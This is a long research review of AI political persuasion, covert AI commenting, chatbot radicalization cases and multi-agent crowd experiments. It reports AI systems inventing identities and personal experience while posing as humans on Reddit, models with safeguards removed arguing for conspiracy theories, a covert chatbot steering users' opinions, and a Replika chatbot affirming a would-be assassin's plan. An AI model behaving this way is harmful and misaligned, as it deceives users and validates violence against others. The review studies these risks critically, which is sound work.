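Propaganda works better when people can converse with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on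 average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of conversing with it. For GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. Reading the message is the closest match in the literature to seeing a hostile post and scrolling on, although these messages were written to change views on British policy, not to win approval for violence.

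Studies of elections have found similar results. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk with a model that argued for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The conversations changed candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to a persona that hides that it is an AI.

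A person may be no more persuasive than a machine. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran a study in Hebrew with 200 participants. Each answered five policy questions, heard from a person or a GPT-4 bot, and answered again. Half chatted on Telegram and half read a written paragraph. People in every group changed 18 to 24 percent of their answers, with negligible differences between groups. However, no group simply answered twice, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. With only fifty people in each group, the study could also easily have missed the advantage of conversation that the British experiments found.

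### Facts, personal details and time

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common fear that these models persuade by tailoring arguments to the individual. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained some of them on demographic and political details as well. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

Factual claims mattered much more. A model told to load its argument with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the facts instruction, compared with 78 percent otherwise. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

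An earlier trial by Salvi and colleagues seems to disagree about tailoring. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that people in that trial changed their minds more after debating a model that had personal information about them than after debating a human, and that the model's advantage shrank without that information. The British experiments are the better guide because they are far larger and directly compare models with and without the information. They also found that extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An extremist group could run a model of that size on a laptop, so safeguards at the big companies may not be enough.

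Much of the effect fades. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month, so a ten-point shift would shrink to about four points if the person heard nothing more on the subject. In the American election study, about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

Propagandists repeat their messages, and a field experiment from November 2026 tested the effect of repetition. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks to get used to it, some of them received a version that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did this only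 where the subject came up naturally, and at most once in a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued about the same subject moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum, these effects would shift the vote by one and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page, 40 percent of the people with the covert chatbot never saw an argument about basic income. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of the movement came from the 60 percent who did see one, they moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. The weekly surveys also showed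 no sign of an effect building up.

This result is reassuring about the risk of radicalizing ordinary users, who ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets. It is less reassuring about a man who already blames a minority for his town's decline, because he will raise the subject himself and have the long conversation.

### Conspiracy theories, violence and action

Basic income is a mild subject, and opinions about it are loosely held. Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist propaganda, which often rests on them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by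 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version, which kept its safeguards, was about as persuasive as the modified one in both directions.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two-thirds, but it could still mislead people with selectively chosen true facts.

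These participants started out undecided, so the experiments do not show that a model can convert a sceptic or strengthen a believer's conviction. The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People outside the laboratory would not normally get that correction.

In the last of the four experiments, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to publish it. Here the effects were no longer symmetric. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than nine points, which could have been chance. People now found the theory more believable but were reluctant to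 say so publicly, perhaps because spreading a false story can damage a reputation.

No published trial appears to have tested whether a model can argue people into supporting violence, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one. In the nearest human study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a Gemini model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers included questions about political violence because such theories could plausibly raise support for it. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), models pushed other models towards extreme positions, and after about ten turns the targets supported violent protest slightly more than a control group did. However, a model's answers to a questionnaire may not resemble a person's.

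Signing a petition is a mild form of action, but it tests whether a chatbot can get people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and packing the conversation with facts helped change attitudes but did not increase signing. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters.

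This fits McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between opinion and action. It also suggests that a persuader with violent aims would gain most from people who are already sympathetic but have not acted. It is unclear how far the result generalizes, because a signature takes a minute and carries no risk.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Participants in all of these studies had agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, however, researchers at the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Users award a "delta" to comments that succeed.

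According to Jaidka and Ahmed, some comments came from models with no special information, some from models that had inferred the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, and some from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post the system wrote sixteen candidate replies, and another model picked the best. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had finished. The moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' draft paper was then no longer publicly available.

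Without the draft, nobody can properly check the success rates it gave. The accounts had public totals of six to twelve deltas each, from an average of about 46 comments, but a delta is weak evidence of a changed mind. Users of this forum have asked to be persuaded, and they award deltas partly as a courtesy to somebody who argued well. Other people were arguing in the same threads. Nobody questioned the users privately before and after, or asked them a month later whether they still held the new view. Any comparison with human commenters would also be unfair, because it would set the best of sixteen drafts against whatever people happened to write.

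The Zurich experiment repeatedly tested a single disguised persuader, not a simulated crowd. The public archive holds 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together in one discussion.

The archive shows what such a persuader writes when its makers care only about winning. Jaidka and Ahmed coded every comment and found that 43 percent claimed an identity for the author, such as a profession or a personal history, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience that no model has had. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. The accounts relied more on authority than human commenters on the forum did, and they disagreed more sharply. Only 16 percent of the comments appealed to what a wider group believes or expects. The archive doesn't record which model wrote each comment. The coding covers the text but not its effect, so it can't show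 which tactics worked.

Invented testimony like the nurse's therefore does not need a crowd. One account can claim to be a nurse in one thread and a veteran in the next.

### Is a private chatbot the greater danger?

Some researchers worry more about a lone user's chatbot than about a crowd of personas. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, a GNET article by Varga (2026), describes how conversations with a chatbot might radicalize a user. Models trained to please tend to agree with users, who become attached to them, and each unchallenged extreme remark makes the next seem normal. No friend or moderator sees the conversations. Varga argues that the resulting beliefs feel like the user's own because the chatbot has reflected his language and reasoning back to him, which makes them harder to distrust than a recruiter or a forum.

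This is a framework, not a finding, and the author's company makes software that monitors conversations between people and AI for signs of radicalization. Tests of chatbots partly support it. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, had analysts pose as users at different stages of radicalization and talk with ten systems about migrants, Jews or women. They scored 1,800 responses for risk on a scale from one to five.

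Arya, the chatbot of the far-right platform Gab, gave high-risk answers in 162 of 180 cases, while the nine mainstream systems did so in about one in thirty. The companion apps Nomi and Replika, which people use for friendship or romance, accepted the user's framing without challenge in 49 percent and about 43 percent of their answers, compared with 3 to 7 percent for Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok. The average risk score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end.

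That rise is small, and part of it may come from the method. The analysts had instructions to press harder wherever a system validated something harmful, which would raise later scores. They had also set up the companions to be "judgement-free" and "edgy", though a lonely user might choose the same settings. A larger limitation is that no real user took part, so the study shows how often a chatbot will agree with an extremist but not how that agreement affects him.

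Ordinary conversations with AI models shift people's views. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six models that had no instruction to persuade, and 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. On average, the changes ran in the same direction as those of citizens who had met to deliberate on the same proposals with balanced briefing material, so a model's influence is not radicalizing by default. Opinions spread slightly further apart after the conversations, but this change was not distinguishable from the one in the control group.

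Varga concedes that in several of the criminal cases, including the car bombing in Las Vegas and the school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, the attacker used a chatbot mainly as a source of information. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which eight people died, fits the argument best. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had built up a detailed profile of the shooter over months and responded with empathy to one grievance after another. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for gun violence in June 2025, and the company closed it, but the shooter opened another. A court still has to establish what the chatbot contributed.

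The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is better documented because some of the messages are public. Chail wanted to kill the Queen in revenge for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre of 1919, in which British colonial forces killed Indian civilians. He told Sarai, his Replika chatbot, that he was an assassin and that killing the Queen was his purpose. It replied that this was "very wise". Days before the attack, he asked whether the chatbot thought he would be able to do it, and it replied that he would.

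ICCT calls AI's part in the plot "pivotal", a stronger claim than these messages support. Chail brought the plan to the conversation, and the grievance behind it was a century old. He was having doubts, and the replies from Sarai, the only confidant he had told, plausibly removed them. Dukić and colleagues describe Sarai as a validating presence that never explicitly advocated terrorism. A human friend might have laughed at him, argued or called the police. The messages don't show whether he would have gone to Windsor without her encouragement.

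More cases of this kind would not show whether chatbots contribute either. If half of a country's young men talk to chatbots, about half of its young male attackers will have chat logs even if chatbots have no effect, and that share will rise as more people use them. To find out, researchers would have to compare attackers with similar men who held similar views but did not attack anyone, or follow people at risk from an early stage. Varga asks for the second kind of study, and nobody seems to have done it. Until then, the strongest evidence that a chatbot could radicalize someone comes from the persuasion experiments, which dealt with policies, candidates and conspiracy theories.

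### What is left for a crowd to add

One well-written message can shift opinion by several points, and one conversation by more, with no sign that anybody else agrees, so the baseline for measuring a simulated crowd's effect is fairly high. Many apparent effects of a crowd could also come from the information in its messages. If thirty replies each contained one new factual claim, and each claim shifted opinion by the 0.30 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025, the replies would add nine points even if the reader paid no attention to how many people were writing. That estimate comes from conversations, though, and probably would not hold for a thread of comments.

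A single chatbot still does some things badly. Someone has to open it and raise the subject, whereas thirty accounts can comment on a post he was going to see anyway. A chatbot can tell its user that plenty of people think as he does, but he sees none of them, and if he knows it is a chatbot, he has no reason to treat its agreement as the view of his neighbours.

A crowd may have the most influence on people like the participants in the conspiracy experiments, who moved towards the theory in private but were unwilling to endorse it publicly. Seeing thirty people openly support the theory would give them no new evidence that it is true, but it might convince them that it is safe to say. If so, the replies should affect how many people repeat the claim more than how many believe it.

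## Why people count agreeing voices as evidence

Informational influence affects a reader who believes the thirty accounts belong to separate people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, measures how much their agreement should change his belief.

### The arithmetic of ten voices

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

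odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help anyone judge whether the claim is true.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Ten people then comment on it. Each has a 0.6 chance of asserting the claim if it is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false, so one person asserting it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

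If the ten made up their minds separately, their ratios multiply. Ten factors of 1.5 come to about 58, so the reader's odds rise to about 58 to 19, or 3 to 1, and his belief rises to about 75 percent. If all ten just relay one such source, the ratio stays at 1.5 because there is only one judgment behind them. The odds become 1.5 to 19, and his belief rises to about 7 percent.

Now suppose he also allows a 1 percent chance that one operator speaks through all ten accounts and would have them assert the claim whether or not it is true. He has to add that possibility to both halves of the ratio:

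- chance that all ten agree if the claim is true: 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0160
- chance that all ten agree if the claim is false: 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The combined ratio falls from about 58 to about 1.6, and the reader's belief in the claim ends up near 8 percent. Ten independent people would all assert even a true claim only about six times in a thousand, whereas one operator's ten voices agree every time. A reader who sees all ten agree should therefore think it about 96 percent likely that one operator is behind them.

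The table gives his final belief for crowds of other sizes.

| Voices, all agreeing | He is sure they are independent | All relay one source | He has a 1% suspicion of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 75% | 7% | 8% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 7% | 5% |

A trusting reader counts every extra voice as more proof. Someone slightly suspicious finds thirty voices less convincing than five, and thirty leave his belief where it started. Even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion would hold his belief to about 25 percent after ten voices. Through this channel, a fake crowd works only on people who do not ask whether the voices are independent, or who wrongly conclude that they are.

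In real threads, people who agree with a post are probably more likely to reply to it, so a run of approving replies is less surprising and less informative than the 0.6 and 0.4 imply. An operator also doesn't need to make every reply agree. But if the ten commenters are genuine, a reader who dismisses them out of suspicion ignores good evidence.

### Do people ask whether the voices are independent?

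The most famous experiments on agreement are a poor guide to why people count agreeing voices as evidence. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had participants say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants, posing as participants, had given the same wrong answer. Most answers were still correct, but a substantial minority followed the group even though the error was easy to see. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined the many repetitions of this experiment and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries.

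Much of the conformity Asch saw was probably normative influence, because far fewer people went along when they could write their answers privately. A silent reader of a forum is closer to that private condition. Most participants also stopped following the group when one ally gave the right answer, so a single real dissenter in a thread might considerably weaken a simulated crowd's influence.

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) ran six experiments on how people estimate the spread of an opinion within a group. When one member kept repeating an opinion, participants inferred that more of the group held it, even when they knew that all the repetitions came from one person. Repetition makes an opinion familiar, and familiar opinions seem common. A single account that keeps repeating an opinion could therefore create some of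 the impression that many accounts create.

The closest test of whether people distinguish ten independent voices from ten that relay the same source is *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019). In each of its five experiments, 240 Americans read short invented texts. The first set of texts was about the Japanese economy. One group read one article predicting that the economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other.

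On a 100-point scale, four experts made people 15 points more confident than the group that had read one article on each side, and one expert cited four times made them 13 points more confident. The single expert was as convincing as the four even among participants who identified every source correctly, so people had not simply overlooked the repetition.

The second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax proposal. Every favourable essay contained the same six facts, so readers of four essays learned no more facts than readers of one. Confidence still rose by 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a shared one. The design holds the arguments constant, but it doesn't separate the effect of more writers from the effect of repetition.

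In another version, participants first said whether they would find articles with separate sources or articles with a shared source more believable. Half chose separate sources. When those people then read the articles, they were 20 points above the baseline with separate sources and 14 points above it with a shared one, a gap that could be chance. With about forty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest discount for shared sources, but these participants clearly did not apply most of the discount they had endorsed.

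Treating repeated reports from one source as extra evidence may be reasonable. If four journalists all turn to one expert, she may be the best one available, and Yousif and colleagues accept that their participants may have reasoned this way. People also give repeated reports less weight when the reports obviously share a source. In the last experiment, the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Confidence rose by 23 points when four students each said they had seen it, but by only 4 when four articles reported one student's sighting.

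Later work found further limits to the illusion. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) suspected that four articles were too few for people to notice the difference. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, they showed participants mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one on each side and then adding nine more to one side in batches of three. Each post came from a different news outlet, but some participants saw a new expert in every post while others saw the same expert throughout.

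Confidence rose in both groups after the first batch, then kept rising for people who saw new experts and stayed flat for people who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result. The experiments were fairly small, with 278 participants in total, but the second was preregistered, and the pattern is consistent with Bayes' rule if people are slow to notice that the posts come from the same expert.

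People also differ in whether they give independent agreement more weight. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading posts from people who disagreed, who agreed independently, or who agreed because they shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, and most gave it the same weight whether or not the sources were independent. Connor Desai and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report that 23 percent consistently preferred independent agreement.

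Clear labelling helps people consider whether agreeing sources are independent. The conference paper *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* states its finding in its title. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports that the illusion shrank when researchers told people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

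The reader of the thirty replies lacks this protection because a simulated crowd hides its shared source behind thirty names. In all these experiments, participants could see the shared source because the same name appeared in post after post. A reader who would eventually discount one expert quoted ten times instead sees a nurse, a soldier and several people his own age. He is in the position of the participants who met a new expert in each post, and their confidence kept rising. People discounted the repeated bear sighting only because they could tell that there had been one witness. The nurse claims to have seen something at work, and several apparent eyewitnesses were the most convincing kind of agreement that Yousif and colleagues tested.

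Repeating the same wording has limits. Connor Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks, and the gain in perceived truth shrank after five to ten readings. They also cite a suggestion that heavy repetition starts to look like an attempt to persuade. Software that rewords each message might avoid this, but the evidence is thin. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), people who saw AI-reworded versions of a false narrative perceived slightly more consensus behind it than a control group did, while identical copies had no significant effect. The difference between the rewordings and the copies could have been due to chance.

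Readers' suspicion of a crowd also depends on whether they like what it says. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023) notes that social media users may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. A reader who already half agrees with a post does not have that motive for dismissing the accounts that support it, though he may be able to spot a fake crowd that supports the other side.

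### Ten invented commenters and one fake vote

Most of these participants read news articles or experts' opinions. *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tested something closer to forum replies, the comments under a blog post. The post either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science. Below it were ten civil comments from ten invented people, who either all accepted the science or all rejected it. Each of 393 Americans saw one of the four combinations.

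The comments had the most effect on what readers thought other readers believed. People guessed that about 64 of every hundred readers would support the post when the commenters agreed with it, and 48 when they opposed it. Readers' own support for the post moved less, from about 3.1 on a five-point scale with hostile comments to 3.4 or 3.5 with friendly ones. The effects were similar for the accurate and misleading posts.

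Belief in climate change itself barely moved. The commenters' position made a significant difference only among the 183 people who had spent a plausible length of time on the comments. Lewandowsky and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which comments changed perceived agreement among readers, which then changed belief. In that model, hostile comments under the accurate post lowered acceptance of the science by 0.13 points out of five. But they did not vary perceived agreement independently of the comments, so the link between perceived agreement and belief is only a correlation.

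The experiment has two other weaknesses as a test of crowd influence. No group read the post without comments, so nobody can tell whether the friendly commenters raised support or the hostile ones lowered it. The ten comments also ran to nearly a thousand words, enough to contain many arguments. When asked whether other people's comments affected their opinion of a post, participants on average chose the midpoint of the scale, whichever comments they had read.

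A vote shows approval or disapproval without giving an argument, which makes it a purer signal. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next person to see such a comment was more likely to upvote it too, and these comments finished with higher scores on average. A fake downvote did much less lasting harm because other users corrected it. Because the experiment took place on a working website without users' knowledge, it is strong evidence that a trivial amount of fake approval can attract real approval. But upvoting takes almost no effort, and a higher score may mean only that people were kinder to a comment that others seemed to like.

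### Fake comments under the news

Astroturfing means disguising a campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested whether it works, using comments like those Russian propagandists have planted under news stories. The experiment had 2,353 participants and covered three issues: the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, the use of toxic gas in Syria, and interference in the 2016 American election.

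According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, participants saw an invented Facebook teaser for a story from a reliable news outlet. Two user comments beneath it cast doubt on Russia's responsibility or, in the Syrian case, the Syrian government's. The researchers used EU vs Disinfo material to help write the comments.

The comments changed people's opinions about the events and made them less certain. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, studied the same three issues but asked participants what they thought the public believed. A few fake comments were enough to bias those estimates toward the comments' position. The two papers share authors, issues and warnings, so they should count as one line of evidence.

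A careful reader would infer almost nothing about what the country thinks from two comments. This result is therefore harder to defend as sensible reasoning than people's confidence in four experts. It also helps an operator, who would not need thirty accounts under every story to create an impression of support.

However, the experiments cannot show how much of the change in opinion came from social proof. The comments gave reasons for doubt, and those reasons might have changed opinions just as much if they had appeared in the article itself or come from a single commenter.

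Uncertainty also increased in the experiments. A government accused of poisoning someone gains when the public is no longer sure who did it. But a recruiter needs readers to become more certain, so the experiments are better evidence about covering up a crime than about building the conviction that might lead someone to commit one.

### Which warnings worked

Zerback and colleagues also tried to protect people with a method psychologists call inoculation. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of the manipulation before the real thing. The full method combines a warning that someone is about to try to change their mind with a rebuttal of arguments the attacker might use.

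One experiment compared three versions of a warning shown before fake comments. The first contained only the warning, the second added a rebuttal of arguments that did not appear in the comments, and the third rebutted the arguments the comments went on to make. Only the third had any clear effect, and that effect was gone after two weeks. It also gave some short-lived protection against overestimating public support for the comments' views, which the other two did not.

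The failure of general warnings here is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a very small suspicion is enough to neutralize ten voices, because agreement between only two comments is not suspicious. Using the same numbers as before, two independent voices have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a 1 percent suspicion lowers it only to 2.18. Even if a warning raised the suspicion to 20 percent, the ratio would still be about 1.5, so a rational reader would still give the two comments some weight. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how general warnings would work against a crowd of thirty, where unanimity itself looks odd.

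The success of the exact rebuttal also suggests that much of the comments' effect came from their arguments. If participants had been responding only to the number of commenters, answering those arguments should not have helped much. This fits the persuasion experiments with chatbots, in which factual claims were the most persuasive element. People may also assume that others find the same arguments convincing as they do, which would explain why the rebuttal lowered their estimates of public support as well.

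These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to protect people from extremist propaganda. Someone would have to guess each argument in advance, and the person running the accounts can easily switch to a new one. EU vs Disinfo notes that propagandists reuse the same few storylines, and asks whether a rebuttal of one version would also work against a slightly different one. The experiments didn't settle that, but the comparison between exact and different rebuttals suggests that a rebuttal may not help much beyond the version it addresses.

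Two weeks of protection is also short when radicalization can take months. Zerback and colleagues recommend continuous campaigns on specific issues instead of one general lesson. Other research offers some support for repeating the lesson. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes a study that tested written, game and video inoculations immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30, and gave some participants a booster at the 10-day mark. The researchers asked whether the effect fades because people forget the lesson or because they lose the motivation to resist. Refreshing people's memory helped the protection last longer. That study was about misinformation in general, and nobody has shown that boosters work against fake commenters.

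### Facts and values

Almost all of this evidence concerns matters of fact. The questions about the lengths of Asch's lines, who poisoned Skripal, and whether the bear was at the school all had correct answers, and the forecast about the Japanese economy could be checked later. The questions about the Swedish tax and genetically modified crops come closer to values, because participants said whether the tax should pass or whether the crops were "a good idea". But both questions rest largely on facts about consequences, and the researchers chose the crops because most adults have no strong prior view of them.

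In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, consensus was more persuasive for claims that people thought were more likely to have a true answer. This makes sense in Bayesian terms, because agreement is evidence only if some fact makes it more or less probable. It isn't obvious what thirty people would have to know for their agreement to be evidence that violence against a minority is justified.

But an extremist post seldom asks its reader to adopt a new moral principle. The one in the opening example justifies violence as self-defence, a principle nearly everyone already accepts. The reader doesn't yet believe that he and his neighbours are under attack, and that is a factual claim, the kind on which agreement carries most weight. The nurse who says she has noticed the same thing at work is vouching for that claim. If he believes her, he can come to accept the violence without changing his values.

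Apparent agreement can also move attitudes that have little to do with evidence. Lewandowsky and colleagues review experiments on prejudice in which researchers manipulated what participants were told about their peers' views of a minority group. Participants' own attitudes shifted towards the supposed consensus, although they had learned nothing new about the minority itself. The shift was larger when the peers belonged to the participant's own group, and it could be long-lasting.

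## Experiments in which groups of AI agents agree

In the experiments described so far, people encountered either a single chatbot or invented commenters whose comments researchers supplied. A few more recent experiments put people in a conversation with several AI agents at once. These are the most direct evidence on the crowd effect, but they are small and their results are not entirely consistent.

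### One, three or five agents with the same arguments

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a clean test. In the study, 93 adults each joined a group chat with one, three or five agents. They discussed whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents' arguments came from a fixed script, which a single agent delivered in full and groups of three or five delivered in turns. The agents took the participant's side on one subject and opposed it on the other. All participants knew the agents were AI.

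When the agents disagreed with the participants, three agents moved participants' opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while one agent moved them 0.16 points away from its position. The gap of 0.67 points is large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but with roughly thirty people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one did.

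Song and colleagues tested whether the number of agents affected opinion on video games and on self-driving cars, running separate tests for agents who agreed and agents who disagreed. Both video game tests came out positive, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, while the self-driving car tests showed no detectable difference. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the number of agents had no effect.) Neither positive result meets the standard correction for running four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

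| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of participants | 38 | 39 | 32 |
| Shift towards agents who disagreed | −0.16 | 0.51 | Not significantly different from one agent |
| Shift away from the midpoint when agents agreed | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Reported pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Found opposing agents' arguments accurate and convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |

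The reader of the thirty replies already half agrees with the post, so the most relevant case for him is when the agents share the participant's view. In that case, five agents pushed people 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, significantly more than three agents did but not significantly more than one did (p = 0.096). Three agents had slightly less effect than one. If more agreeing agents reinforced people's leanings more strongly, the effect of three should have fallen between the effects of one and five.

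Song and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the agents' position, which gives another reason for doubt. When the agents agreed with the participant, the number of agents made no significant difference to this measure (p = 0.54). If people already agree with the agents and stay on the same side of the question, moving towards the agents is the same as moving away from the middle, so the two measures should nearly match. One possible reason they don't is that some people ended up more extreme on the opposite side. The experiment therefore gives no solid evidence that a crowd reinforces an existing leaning, though it was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

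People who met five agents felt more pressure to agree than people who met one, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for both topics, although their average was still just below the midpoint. One of them compared the agents to a high school clique, "like mean girls but with AI". The number of agents had no detectable effect on informational influence and no consistent effect on how many people found the arguments convincing. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of the same system, so several agents making the same point sound like repetition. That would be sensible reasoning, since several agents relaying one source provide no more evidence than one agent does.

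If this explanation is right, personas that pass for separate people could have an informational influence that openly artificial agents lack, and the experiment understates the influence of a disguised crowd. In another way, the experiment probably overstates that influence. A host agent asked participants for their opinions, which does not happen to silent readers of a forum thread. According to one participant, the host also pointed out that "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree". The agents praised one another's arguments by name. These features made the agents feel like a group, but they also mean that the conditions differed in more than the number of agents.

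Age may also have distorted the comparison. Participants in the five-agent group were on average about seven years younger than the others, and within that group younger people tended to report more pressure.

Song and colleagues attribute the weaker persuasion by five agents to reactance, arguing that the agents' unanimous opposition felt like a threat to people's freedom to decide. But the study did not measure reactance, and a drop like this could easily occur by chance in groups of this size.

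The effect of three agents also looks modest compared with that of one good chatbot. A shift of 0.51 points is about a tenth of the scale, whereas the chatbots in the British experiments moved people who disagreed with them by 15 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the scales and samples differ. But Song's single agent didn't persuade people on average, and its script included lines such as an invitation to sit back, relax and let the car do the work. The experiment shows at most that several agents can make a weak argument more persuasive, which leaves open what they would add to a strong one.

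### Agents that disagree or change their minds

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, used three agents in every condition and varied whether they supported or opposed the participant. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed one question of fact and one of values with agents running on GPT-4o. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two were supportive. The diffusion condition began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth of the four rounds. Participants rated their opinion and confidence at the start and after each round.

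On questions of fact, unanimous opposition produced the largest and earliest changes of opinion. On questions of value, the pattern of agreement among the agents made little difference, and Lee and Lee conclude that personal values dominated. A shorter analysis, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports a gap between the majority and diffusion conditions on factual questions of 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round. These figures count movement both toward the agents and away from them. When the researchers took direction into account, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

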